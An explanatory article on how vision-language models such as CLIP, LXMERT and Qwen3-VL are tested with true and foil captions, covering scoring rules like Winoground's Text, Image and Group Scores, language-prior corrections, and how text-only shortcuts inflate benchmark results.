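# Matching Tests, Ablation, Attention Maps and Probes as Evidence of What Vision-Language Models Understand

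## What is being measured, and in which models

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images together with text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) defines it broadly as a function that takes visual and textual input and returns text, a score or some other structured output. People use these models to search photo collections, caption pictures and answer questions about charts or medical scans. The network learns from captioned images, often hundreds of millions of them, during a long first phase called pretraining. Developers do not write rules for recognising a dog or a verb, so finding out what the network has learned is a research problem of its own.

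A common approach is to show the model an image with a true caption and a slightly altered false one, and see which caption it scores higher. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (Beňová, Košecká and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph from SVO-Probes, a dataset for testing whether models recognise subjects, verbs and objects. The true caption is "A person walking on a trail" and the false one is "A person runs on the trail".

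If a model gives the true caption the higher score, it may have recognized that the person is walking. But the captions also differ in grammar ("walking" against "runs") and in an article, so a model with a mild preference for captions in the "-ing" form would pass without using the picture. If the model scores the false caption higher, it may be unable to tell walking from running, or something else about the wording may have affected the score. The evidence needed to say that the model understands the verb depends on how the model computes a score from the picture and caption, and on what "understands" means.

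### From picture and caption to a score

Vision-language models first turn their input into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an embedding, a vector whose values are learned during training. The image also becomes vectors, one for each small square patch or one for each region where a detector has found an object. A stack of layers then recalculates the vectors, one layer after another. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

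In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all of these models, the recalculation relies on attention. Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, describe the operation in general form. To update a vector $x$, the layer compares it with every vector $y_j$ in its context, computes a score $a_j$ for each comparison, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(a_j)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)}$$

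The output is the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_j y_j$. An attention weight of 0.4 between "walking" and the region around the person means that the region's vector is multiplied by 0.4 in the sum that one attention computation produces for that word. The weight alone does not show that the region affected the final answer.

Fusion encoders, such as Tan and Bansal's LXMERT, ViLBERT, VisualBERT and UNITER, process image and text tokens together. For the trail photograph, an object detector first supplies LXMERT with 36 regions, each with a vector of 2,048 visual features and the coordinates of its box. The caption enters as tokens with a special summary token in front. Words and regions pass through separate layers, then through five shared layers in which every word can attend to every region and vice versa. A small classifier uses the last hidden state of the summary token to compute the probability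 that the image and sentence match. When Beňová and colleagues gave LXMERT the photograph with the caption "The person ran on the trail", it assigned a probability of 98.72% to a mismatch.

The classifier acquires this skill through a training objective known as image-text matching. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *UNITER*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITM}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \log s(w,v) + (1-y)\log(1-s(w,v))\,]$$

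where $s(w,v)$ is the score for words $w$ and image regions $v$, and $y$ is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one. The false pairs matter a great deal for everything that follows. UNITER's training creates them by swapping in a random image or sentence from elsewhere in the data; LXMERT's replaces the sentence, half of the time, with one from another image. A random wrong caption for the trail photograph is far more likely to describe a kitchen or a giraffe than somebody running, so the nouns alone are enough to reject it. As Beňová and colleagues point out, this makes the training task easier than telling apart two captions that differ in one word.

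Fusion encoders also train on masked-word prediction. The training procedure selects about 15% of the tokens, hides most of them, and rewards the model for recovering the originals from the remaining words $w_{\setminus m}$ and the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\mathbb{E}\, \log P(w_m \mid w_{\setminus m}, v)$$

Tan and Bansal give an example in which the hidden word, "carrot", can be identified from the picture but not from the sentence alone. With "walking" hidden in the true trail caption, LXMERT's top prediction was "walking", at 66%. The 66% alone does not show how much the picture contributed, because people usually walk on trails and the model could have used that expectation. An expectation based on text alone is called the language prior. The loss is lower when the model predicts the correct word, whether the prediction came from the picture or the prior.

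A dual encoder keeps image and text apart until the very end. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. One network turns the trail photograph into a single vector $u$, another turns a caption into a single vector $v$, and the score is their cosine similarity,

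$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls to −1 as they turn to opposite directions. The "walking" caption and the "runs" caption each get a vector, and the test comes down to which of the two lies closer to the photograph's. That vector is the same whichever caption arrives. Anything that separates walking from running must already be in it, in a form that lines up with the text side.

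CLIP's training objective is contrastive. From a batch of $N$ pairs the model computes all $N \times N$ similarities, and the loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}$$

with a learned constant $\tau$ that sets how sharply the scores separate; a mirror-image term does the same for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each photograph's true caption competes with 32,767 others. That is a harder contest than a single random caption, but unless the batch happens to contain a runner on a similar trail, nothing in it depends on the verb. They chose this objective because predicting the exact words of a caption was slow to learn, and settled for predicting which text as a whole goes with which image. CLIP therefore has no output that could fill in a missing word. A newer dual encoder, SigLIP 2, replaces the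 contest with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pairing in the batch, and Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, add captioning and the prediction of masked image patches to its training.

Generative vision-language models, the kind behind present-day assistants, are language models that receive image features as tokens and write text. In Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a vision encoder built on SigLIP 2 processes the image, a small connecting network merges each 2×2 block of features into one visual token, and the language model takes these tokens in alongside the words. The objective is next-word prediction. The model assigns a text $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the probability

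$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, v)$$

and training raises the probability of the text that actually accompanied the image. Qwen3-VL starts from a finished language model; its first training stage adjusts only the connecting network, and later stages adjust everything. A strong language prior is thus in place before the first picture arrives.

In these models, a token can usually attend only to the tokens before it, so the order of image and text matters. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Google's Gemma 3 turns an image into 256 visual tokens, which attend to one another but not to a question placed after them. If a caption follows the image, the hidden states of the visual tokens are therefore as independent of it as CLIP's image vector is. But the caption's tokens can attend to all 256 visual tokens,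 layer after layer, whereas CLIP compares the caption with a single image vector once.

To get a matching score from a generative model, one can compare the probabilities of the two captions given the photograph, or ask whether a caption fits and take the probability of "yes" as the next word. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, use the yes-or-no method for one of two search models built on Qwen3-VL. For the other, they take the hidden state of a final token as a vector and compare vectors by cosine similarity, which turns a generative model into a dual encoder. Older designs also mix the types. ALBEF, one of the models in *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding* (2023), encodes image and caption separately before fusing them, and is trained with contrastive, matching and masked-word losses together. A result reported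 for a model is therefore often a result for one of its outputs, and another output of the same network may give a different result.

### Three claims about understanding

"The model understands the verb" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the model's hidden states encode whether the person is walking or running, meaning that they carry information about it. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how different sciences talk about representation, treats this as the least restrictive notion of representation. Under it, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents that thing, even if the state never affects anything downstream. By that standard the raw pixels already encode the verb, since a person can read it off them. Researchers usually want to know whether the information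 is in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that the information affects its output. If so, changing only the "walking" part of a hidden state would change the caption scores. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to list criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Misrepresentation can help explain a model's errors. If LXMERT had accepted the "ran" caption, one explanation would be that an internal state represented running when the image showed walking, and the rest of the network processed that state as usual.

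A model has to encode a property to use it, but it may also encode properties it doesn't use. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) makes this point about language models, describing extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) found the gap in experiments. The networks it tested met several of the conditions that philosophers place on having a concept, but failed those concerning causality.

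The third claim is that the model generalises, meaning that it can apply the verb to new combinations. A model could use verb information correctly on hikers and still have learned "person walking on trail" as a single unit, with no separate notion of walking to apply to a robot on a rooftop. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found a related problem with abstract puzzles, which AI models sometimes solved through shortcuts rather than the abstraction the designers intended. The paper argues against inferring high competence from high performance. Generalisation is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by understanding a word, but it is also the hardest of the three claims to establish, because one has to know, or at least control, what the training data contained.

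### Validity and its two errors

A test is valid to the extent that its scores are evidence for the claim people draw from them. Psychologists developed this idea, called construct validity, for traits such as personality that can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applied it to 445 benchmarks for large language models, some of them with images. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

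That evidence often consists of correlations. Scores on a test should rise and fall with scores on similar tests, but not with scores on unrelated ones. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between its own visual test and a broad multimodal exam, and of 0.02 with a benchmark for reading text in images. This is more evidence than most benchmarks provide, but it isn't conclusive. One component of the visual test correlates at 0.93 with the text-reading benchmark, even though the test as a whole seems unrelated to it. Two benchmarks will also correlate just as well if they share a shortcut rather than an ability.

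A model can pass an invalid test without having the ability being tested. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks of this general type and found that rules that ignore the image, such as choosing by caption length, did about as well as CLIP models. Similarly, in an example from Sun (2026), *Seeing without Looking*, a model answering questions about a picture keeps reporting a baseball glove after the visual evidence for it has been heavily damaged. A model can often guess correctly about ordinary scenes because the likely answer is usually right. On a benchmark of images that defy common sense, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, measured about 60% accuracy for the best closed model and 96.04% for people.

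The opposite error occurs when a model has the ability but fails the test. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces many such failures to auxiliary demands, which are things a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For instance, language models do worse when asked to judge explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical than on more direct measures of their syntax. Output format is another auxiliary demand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer a question in the required form but shows the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative continuations. The trail photograph could itself cause a failure if it caught the person in a stride that might pass for a jog.

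Researchers have several methods for getting around these errors. Generalisation has no method of its own, since it depends on which images and captions the experimenter puts into the test. For encoding and use the division is clearer:

- A matching test compares the scores of true and altered captions without further training, and bears on use, because the score should depend on the verb in the picture.
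- Guided masking hides the verb in the true caption and checks whether the model predicts it; Beňová and colleagues proposed it after matching tests had produced a bleak verdict on verbs, and it is evidence of use only to the extent that the image improves the prediction.
- Input ablation removes or degrades part of the input, such as the region containing the person, and measures how far the output changes, which shows whether the model uses that part.
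- A relevancy map marks the words or image regions that an explanation method credits for an output, and so offers a hypothesis about use.
- A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a frozen model's hidden states; it addresses encoding, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that its success leaves open whether the model itself relies on the property.
- An interchange intervention takes a hidden state from one run, say on a photograph of a runner, and inserts it into the run on the walker; if the preferred caption switches to "runs", that is direct evidence of use.

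## How a zero-shot matching test works

In a zero-shot matching test, researchers use a model's match score without training the model further on the task. They choose a phenomenon, such as verbs or counting, and collect pictures with true captions. They alter each caption, or find a contrasting picture, so that image and text no longer match. People check the pairs, the model scores them, and a scoring rule turns the scores into a percentage.

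### Making the false caption

Researchers call the altered caption a foil. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, made foils by replacing one noun in human-written captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They paired nouns from the same broad category, such as bicycle and motorcycle. They replaced a noun only if at least two of the picture's captions used it, and never with the name of something else labelled in the picture. If several foils remained, they kept the one that a captioning system rated most probable, so that few foils would be easy to detect from odd wording alone. The models of 2017 had to be trained on 197,788 of the resulting caption pairs before being tested on another 99,480, so FOIL-it did not begin as a zero-shot test.

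Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2022), in *VALSE*, used the match scores of pretrained models directly and went beyond nouns to six phenomena:

| Phenomenon | True caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There are no animals shown. | There are animals shown. |
| Plurality | A small copper vase with some flowers in it. | A small copper vase with exactly one flower in it. |
| Counting | There are four zebras. | There are six zebras. |
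| Spatial relations | A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table. | A cat plays with a pocket knife underneath a table. |
| Actions | A man shouts at a woman. | A woman shouts at a man. |
| Coreference | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No. | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? Yes. |

A foil that said "a flower" would still be true of a vase with several flowers, so it says "exactly one flower". If only foils contained such phrases, a model could spot the foils without the picture, so the true captions contain them too. One version of the counting test uses numbers of four or more in the true captions and zero to three in the foils. A model that favours small numbers, which are the most frequent, will do badly on it.

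Swapping words in a caption, unlike replacing one, adds no new word. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built their benchmark ARO on swaps, using a dataset in which people had labelled objects, attributes and relations. In 23,937 cases, the two sides of a relation change places, so that "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". In another 28,748, two attributes change places, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". Recognising the horse and the grass is not enough to pass, though a model may be able to reject "the grass is eating the horse" as implausible without using the picture. A separate part of ARO scrambles a caption in four ways and asks the model to pick the original from the five versions.

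Winoground, by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), adds a second image. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Each caption is true of one image and is the foil for the other. Four specialists wrote the captions and searched a commercial photo library for matching images, which is slow work. Yuksekgonul and colleagues object that 400 items spread over many phenomena are too few to support statistical conclusions about any one of them.

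### Checking the pairs

A foil has to be false, but editing a caption automatically does not guarantee that. For some phenomena, Parcalabescu and colleagues first ran a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. If the caption is "A mother scolds her son", the foil "A mother talks to her son" doesn't work, because it follows from the caption. "A mother encourages her son" works because it contradicts the caption. "A mother camps with her son" could be true or false, so someone has to check it against the picture.

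Three people then looked at every item without knowing which text was the foil. An item stayed in if at least two of them judged that the caption described the picture and the foil did not. Of all items, 87.7% passed, and all three people agreed on 64.5%. Agreement was lower for prepositions, where all three agreed on only 52.3% of the items.

These figures measure the quality of the items and can't be compared with a model's score, because the annotators saw both texts together, with the differing words in bold, whereas a model scores one image-caption pair at a time. Thrush and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by showing crowd workers one image and one caption and asking whether the two matched. Their human match score was the share of "yes" answers from at least ten people.

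### Scoring one image with two captions

The simplest rule is yes/no accuracy. The model accepts a pair if its score exceeds a fixed threshold, usually a match probability of 50%, and accuracy is the share of true captions and foils it classifies correctly. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Pairwise ranking drops the threshold. For an image $I$ with caption $C$ and foil $F$, the model is right if

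$$s(C,I) > s(F,I)$$

where $s$ is the match score. Chance is again 1/2. CLIP can only take the test in this form, because its cosine similarity has no natural cut-off between match and mismatch.

The two rules can give the same model very different scores. On VALSE's plurality items, the fusion encoder ViLBERT accepted 98.5% of the true captions but rejected only 2.1% of the foils, for an accuracy of 50.3%. It reached 61.2% by ranking, so its scores contained some information that the threshold discarded. LXMERT scored 55.8% on the existence items with a threshold and 78.6% by ranking.

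Parcalabescu and colleagues report a third measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair outscores a randomly chosen false one. The two pairs usually involve different pictures. On existence, LXMERT's AUROC was 60.5%, well below the 78.6% it achieved when comparing captions of the same picture. Its scores evidently vary from picture to picture for reasons unrelated to whether the caption is true, which matters a great deal when a test compares images.

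### Scoring two images with two captions

For an item with images $I_0$ and $I_1$ and captions $C_0$ and $C_1$, Thrush and colleagues define three scores. An item passes on Text Score if each image picks its own caption:

$$s(C_0,I_0) > s(C_1,I_0) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_0,I_1)$$

It passes on Image Score if each caption picks its own image:

$$s(C_0,I_0) > s(C_0,I_1) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_1,I_0)$$

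An item passes on Group Score if it passes on both Text Score and Image Score. Each reported figure is the share of items that pass. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) uses the names Text Score and Image Score the other way round, so readers comparing papers need to check the definitions.

Suppose a model produces these four scores:

| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
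| Image 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Image 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Text Score compares along the rows. Image 0 scores higher with caption 0 (0.30 against 0.28) and image 1 with caption 1 (0.34 against 0.33), so the item passes. Image Score compares down the columns. Caption 1 correctly scores higher with image 1, but caption 0 also scores higher with image 1 (0.33) than with image 0 (0.30). The item therefore fails on Image Score and, as a result, on Group Score.

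This model would get full marks if it only had to rank the two captions for each image, but no score threshold would classify more than three of the four image-caption pairs correctly, because image 1 scores higher than image 0 with either caption. Such offsets are common. In *Where Compositionality Hides*, Anudeep and Poddar (2026) attribute about 60% of Image Score failures to an offset between the two images alone.

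The chance levels follow from treating the four scores as independent random numbers. For Text Score, two comparisons must be correct, each with probability 1/2, and they share no scores, so chance is 1/4. The same holds for Image Score. For Group Score, both true pairs must outscore both false ones. Six combinations of two pairs are equally likely to rank highest, and only one is correct, so chance is 1/6. (The table in *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding* gives 12.5%, which does not follow from Winoground's definition.) *Test-Time Matching* (2025) proves a related rule for items with more captions than images. If each of $m$ images is matched to one of $k$ captions, random scores get every match right with probability $1/k^m$, which is 1/5 for ARO's scrambled captions, where there is one image and five captions.

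| Rule | What has to be right | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no accuracy | One verdict on one pair | 1/2 |
| Pairwise ranking | One image picks its caption over a foil | 1/2 |
| Text Score | Both images pick their captions | 1/4 |
| Image Score | Both captions pick their images | 1/4 |
| Group Score | All four comparisons | 1/6 |

Crowd workers reached 89.5% on Text Score, 88.5% on Image Score and 85.5% on Group Score. CLIP reached 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%. Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested fell below chance on Image and Group Score. A model that knows nothing about how the images and captions match can also score below chance. If it always favours one image, whatever the caption, it gets an Image Score of zero. If it scores only the caption and ignores the image, it gets a Text Score of zero, since it picks the same caption for both images. This is the main advantage of the two-image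 design over a single image with a foil, where a preference for certain wordings can produce a high score.

### Scoring a generative model

For a generative model, the match score is either the probability of the caption or the probability of answering "yes" to a question about the caption. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability $P(t \mid v)$ that the model would produce caption $t$ given image $v$. The model can compute this in a single pass over the finished caption, without generating any text.

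The language prior enters this score directly. By Bayes' rule, the comparison between two captions splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(t_1 \mid v)}{P(t_2 \mid v)} = \frac{P(v \mid t_1)}{P(v \mid t_2)} \cdot \frac{P(t_1)}{P(t_2)}$$

The first factor reflects how well each caption accounts for the picture, and the second, the prior, reflects how common each caption is. For example, a photograph might show people posing in a kitchen. If the model gives "people are cooking in a kitchen" three times the probability of "people are posing in a kitchen" before it receives any picture, the first factor must be more than three times as large for "posing" as for "cooking" for the true caption to score higher. The paper corrects for this by dividing by the prior, using the score $P(t \mid v)/P(t)^{\alpha}$. An $\alpha$ of 0 leaves the prior in, and an $\alpha$ of 1 removes it completely. $P(t)$ can be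 estimated by averaging the caption's probability over many images, or over images of random noise.

The other method is to ask the model whether the caption matches the image. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) turns the caption into a question, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the match score, called VQAScore. The formula no longer includes the caption's own probability, although a model may still be more likely to answer "Yes" when the scene is familiar.

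Some systems answer only "yes" or "no", without giving a probability. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a model passes a Winoground item only when it accepts both true pairs and rejects both false ones. The Text, Image and Group Scores are then identical, and flipping a coin for each pair succeeds one time in 16, so the usual chance levels no longer apply. In the comparison by Lin, Pathak and colleagues, each of two program-writing systems has the same result on all three scores, as expected from yes-or-no answers: 3.5% for VisProg and 7.8% for ViperGPT. The handling of ties also affects scores. Winoground's rule counts a tie as a failure, while the ranking formula published with VALSE counts it as a success.

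### How researchers build and use these tests now

The older benchmarks are still in use, but newer ones control the image as closely as the caption. *CompoSET* (2026) starts with an image and its caption, changes one visual element, and changes the caption to match. The paper criticises foils that change only the text, because they cannot test whether a model can tell two similar images apart. It also criticises contrasting photographs of different scenes, because they differ in many ways besides the one being tested. *CompoSET* scores matching in both directions and includes captions of several lengths to test whether a model still responds to the change when more words surround it.

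Models now also write foils. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) prompts Qwen2-VL, a generative model, to write five false captions for each image. Each should resemble the original caption in style and length and sound plausible, but get at least one important visual detail wrong.

Other tests give models more candidates to choose from. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) uses two existing benchmarks, including SVO-Probes, but has models search the whole collection for a match instead of choosing between two candidates. A large collection may contain more than one picture that fits a caption, so human annotators judged what the models retrieved, with OpenAI's o3 as an additional judge. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) selects easily confused images from a pool of 5,000 and leaves the captions unchanged. It compares models that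 produce vectors with large language models that rank the candidates.

Some recent work tests more phenomena. *Hit or Be Hit* (Zgreabăn, Gatt and Mosteiro, 2025) extends VALSE's approach to sentences about giving something to someone and to passive sentences, with foils such as "A player is hit by a ball" for the caption "A ball is hit by a player". CLIP and two other dual encoders scored roughly at chance. *MiSCHiEF* (2026) uses closely matched image-caption pairs to test models on safety and culture.

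Researchers also use match scores to judge other systems. *DEPICT* (2026) uses the VQAScore question as one part of a measure of how faithfully an image generator follows its prompt, and *BEiTScore* (2026) reports Winoground's three scores for a model designed to rate captions.

### From a score to a claim about understanding

Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues (2024) explicitly state the reasoning behind foil tests in *VILMA*, a benchmark of the same type for video: if the foil changes a preposition, success should reflect an understanding of spatial relations. For a verb test with items like the trail photograph, concluding from a high score that the model understands the verb requires four premises.

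1. The items are sound: the caption is true of the picture and the foil is false.
2. The verb is the only useful difference. Nothing else in the wording or the picture helps to tell the true pair from the false one.
3. The score tracks how well the text fits the picture, and the scoring rule preserves that information.
4. The items are representative, so that success on these verbs and pictures carries over to others.

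If the first three hold and the model scores clearly above chance, it uses information about the verb. The stronger claim that it generalises also requires the fourth.

Human checking supports the first premise well. The second is harder to ensure, so Kesen and colleagues pair each main test with an easier "proficiency" test. For example, a model has to decide whether somebody is folding paper or laundry before it decides whether a sheet of paper ends up folded or unfolded. A model that passes the main test but fails the easier one has probably found a shortcut. When Kesen and colleagues counted only successes on both tests, scores fell considerably.

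Some evidence also contradicts the third premise. When Zgreabăn and colleagues had CLIP choose between an active and a passive caption that were both true of the picture, it chose the active one 64% of the time on one dataset. On the fourth premise, they note that VALSE's designers selected phenomena they considered pervasive in language without showing that these phenomena are pervasive.

Concluding from a low score that the model does not understand the verb requires sound items too, and two more premises.

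5. A model that understood the verb would pass. The test makes no other demand that could cause a failure, such as recognising a tiny object or choosing between two captions that both roughly fit.
6. The match score draws on whatever the network has encoded about the verb.

Shekhar and colleagues relied on the fifth premise. They argued that a system that integrates vision and language as people do should spot foils easily, so the models they tested, which failed to, do not integrate the two. The sixth premise is a separate assumption about the network's design. In CLIP, for example, it fails if the image and text vectors both distinguish walking from running but do so along different directions.

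## High matching scores without understanding

A high score on a foil test is evidence that a model uses the verb, colour or relation that the foil changes only if the foil and the true caption differ in no other way. In many benchmarks, they also differ in how natural they sound. People wrote the true captions to describe pictures, while a program made the foils by replacing or swapping words, which often produces odd sentences. A model can then pick the true caption without the picture, just by judging which caption reads more naturally.

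### How a foil gives itself away

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, identified two defects that mark a caption as a foil. Some foils make little sense, such as "olives and grapes inside a plate", and others are ungrammatical, such as "There is a words". They scored the plausibility of each caption with Vera, a language model, and its grammar with another model. In three benchmarks, ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList, the true caption usually scored higher than the foil.

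They then tested both text-only models by always choosing the caption with the higher score, and ran 17 pretrained CLIP models on the same items. On ARO's attribute test, where a foil might read "the open cat and the crouched door", Vera scored 82.59%, while the best CLIP model, RN50, scored 63.37%.

| Task | Chance | Better text-only model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 82.6% (Vera) | 63.4% |
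| ARO, relations | 50% | 61.7% (Vera) | 53.9% |
| ARO, scrambled COCO captions | 20% | 74.3% (grammar) | 44.9% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 16.7% | 70.8% (Vera) | 32.7% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50% | 85.7% (Vera) | 77.0% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50% | 82.5% (Vera) | 87.9% |

A text-only model came first on nine of the ten tasks in the comparison, all except VL-CheckList's objects.

If CLIP passed these tests by judging plausibility, it would have scored closer to Vera. But the comparison shows that a model can score 80% on ARO's attributes without the picture, so the same score from another model would be little evidence that it understands images. The risk of a misleading score is greatest for models whose developers trained them on foils of the same kind.

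### Repairing the foils

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe. They asked ChatGPT to write sensible, grammatical foils, or false captions. It made each foil by replacing, swapping or adding an object or attribute, or by replacing a relation. They then checked the foils against the pictures by hand, because changing "child" to "girl", for example, may leave a caption true.

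The third stage removed items until the two text-only models scored no better than chance. Hsieh and colleagues plotted each item as a point on a square, using the plausibility gap and grammar gap between its two captions as coordinates. They divided the square into 100 × 100 cells, paired each cell with the one where both gaps have the opposite sign, and kept the same number of items from both. For example, if one cell held 40 items whose true caption read better by a certain amount, and its mirror cell held 10 whose foil read better by that amount, they kept 10 from each. On the remaining 7,512 items, Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on every type of foil, and the grammar model scored exactly 50%.

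SugarCrepe also allowed a fairer test of NegCLIP, a method that trains CLIP further on true captions mixed with foils. Hsieh and colleagues compared it with CLIP trained further on the same COCO captions without foils. On swaps made by the older method, training with foils raised accuracy from 68.8% to 94.5%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, it raised accuracy only from 70.8% to 76.2%, while people scored 99.5%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from learning to recognise the defects of machine-made foils.

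But SugarCrepe's foils had defects that its filter had missed. Udandarao and colleagues gave its captions to LLaMA2-13B, a language model that received no pictures, and chose the caption with the higher log-probability. A caption's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are all negative or zero, so longer captions tend to score lower. Some of SugarCrepe's foils add an object, turning "an elephant" into "an elephant and a squirrel". LLaMA2 was right 92.0% of the time on these foils. When Udandarao and colleagues divided the sum by the number of tokens, its accuracy fell to 16.3%, far below chance, which showed that it had been rejecting the foils because of their length and not because of any oddity in their wording.

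A captioning model that was not shown the pictures at test time averaged 79.0% on SugarCrepe, and 82.4% after further training on COCO. A standard CLIP model, which did see the pictures, averaged 72.9%. COCO's annotators wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so familiarity with the annotators' style helps a model tell the two apart.

The filter failed because it balanced the items only for the two models it used. One of them, a grammar model, averages 52.7% on SugarCrepe. Two models with the same architecture but trained on other language tasks reach 67.8% and 68.5%, and a larger one, Flan-T5-XL, reaches 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source instead of filtering them afterwards.

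An average score can hide the parts of a benchmark that still test whether a model uses the picture. When SugarCrepe replaces one object with another, the best text-only model scores 71.6% and CLIP scores 90.9%. That lead is hard to explain unless CLIP uses the picture. On VALSE's counting items with small numbers, no text-only model exceeds 51.0%, while CLIP scores 62.5%. But on VALSE items like "A man shouts at a woman", LLaMA2 scores 88.6% without the picture and CLIP scores 68.6% with it.

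### The language prior in a generative score

A generative model can take a text-only shortcut even when nobody has trained it on foils, because its score $P(t \mid v)$ for a caption $t$ and a picture $v$ includes the language prior. Whether the prior helps depends on the benchmark. Lin and colleagues make this precise in their work on language priors. They assume that a given caption goes with the same kinds of picture in training and in the test, but that captions may differ in frequency. Bayes' rule then gives

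$$P_{\text{test}}(t \mid v) \;\propto\; P(v \mid t)\,P_{\text{test}}(t) \;\propto\; P(t \mid v)\,\frac{P_{\text{test}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ is the caption's probability under the training data and $P_{\text{test}}(t)$ its probability of being a true caption in the benchmark. If the foils are gibberish, captions that are improbable in training are also improbable as true captions in the test. The fraction is then about 1, and the uncorrected score is the best one to use. If true captions and foils are equally natural, $P_{\text{test}}(t)$ is the same for both, and the best score divides by $P(t)$. The corrected score $P(t \mid v)/P(t)^{\alpha}$ covers both cases, with $\alpha$ at 0 for the first and at 1 for the second, and values in between suit benchmarks that mix the two. One to three images of random noise are enough to estimate $P(t)$.

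Lin and colleagues tested this on BLIP, a model with a captioning output. On ARO's scrambled captions for photographs from Flickr, where chance is 20%, using the estimate of $P(t)$ alone gave the right caption 99.1% of the time. Adding the picture raised this to only 99.5%, so the picture contributed almost nothing to the score. Accuracy fell to 44.5% when the prior was divided out completely. That figure may understate what BLIP gets from the picture, because full division tends to inflate the scores of rare texts, and scrambled sentences are very rare.

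The correction helps on Winoground, whose captions are more natural. Full correction raised the Text Score of LLaVA-1.5, another generative model, from 36.3% to 44.3%. Its Image Score stayed at 37.0% because that metric compares two pictures for the same caption, and the correction divides both pictures' scores by the same number, which cannot change which one is higher.

Lin and colleagues obtained their best results by tuning $\alpha$ on labelled items from the benchmark. On SugarCrepe's replacement foils, BLIP scored 93.3% without correction, 83.2% with full correction and 95.1% with the tuned value. The tuned score is not the best evidence of understanding, because tuning also adapts the score to how natural the benchmark's foils are. The drop under full correction fits Udandarao and colleagues' finding that SugarCrepe's true captions are still more probable than its foils.

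### True captions that look like foils

If every altered caption in a benchmark is false, a model can do well by detecting alterations without working out whether they change the meaning, even if the foils are perfectly natural. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* with "hard positives", altered captions that remain true. For "cutting board next to pan", the foil is "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive is "cutting board near pan". They wrote 27,443 hard positives by replacement, as in this example, and 28,748 by swapping, such as "the open door and the crouched cat" for "the crouched cat and the open door".

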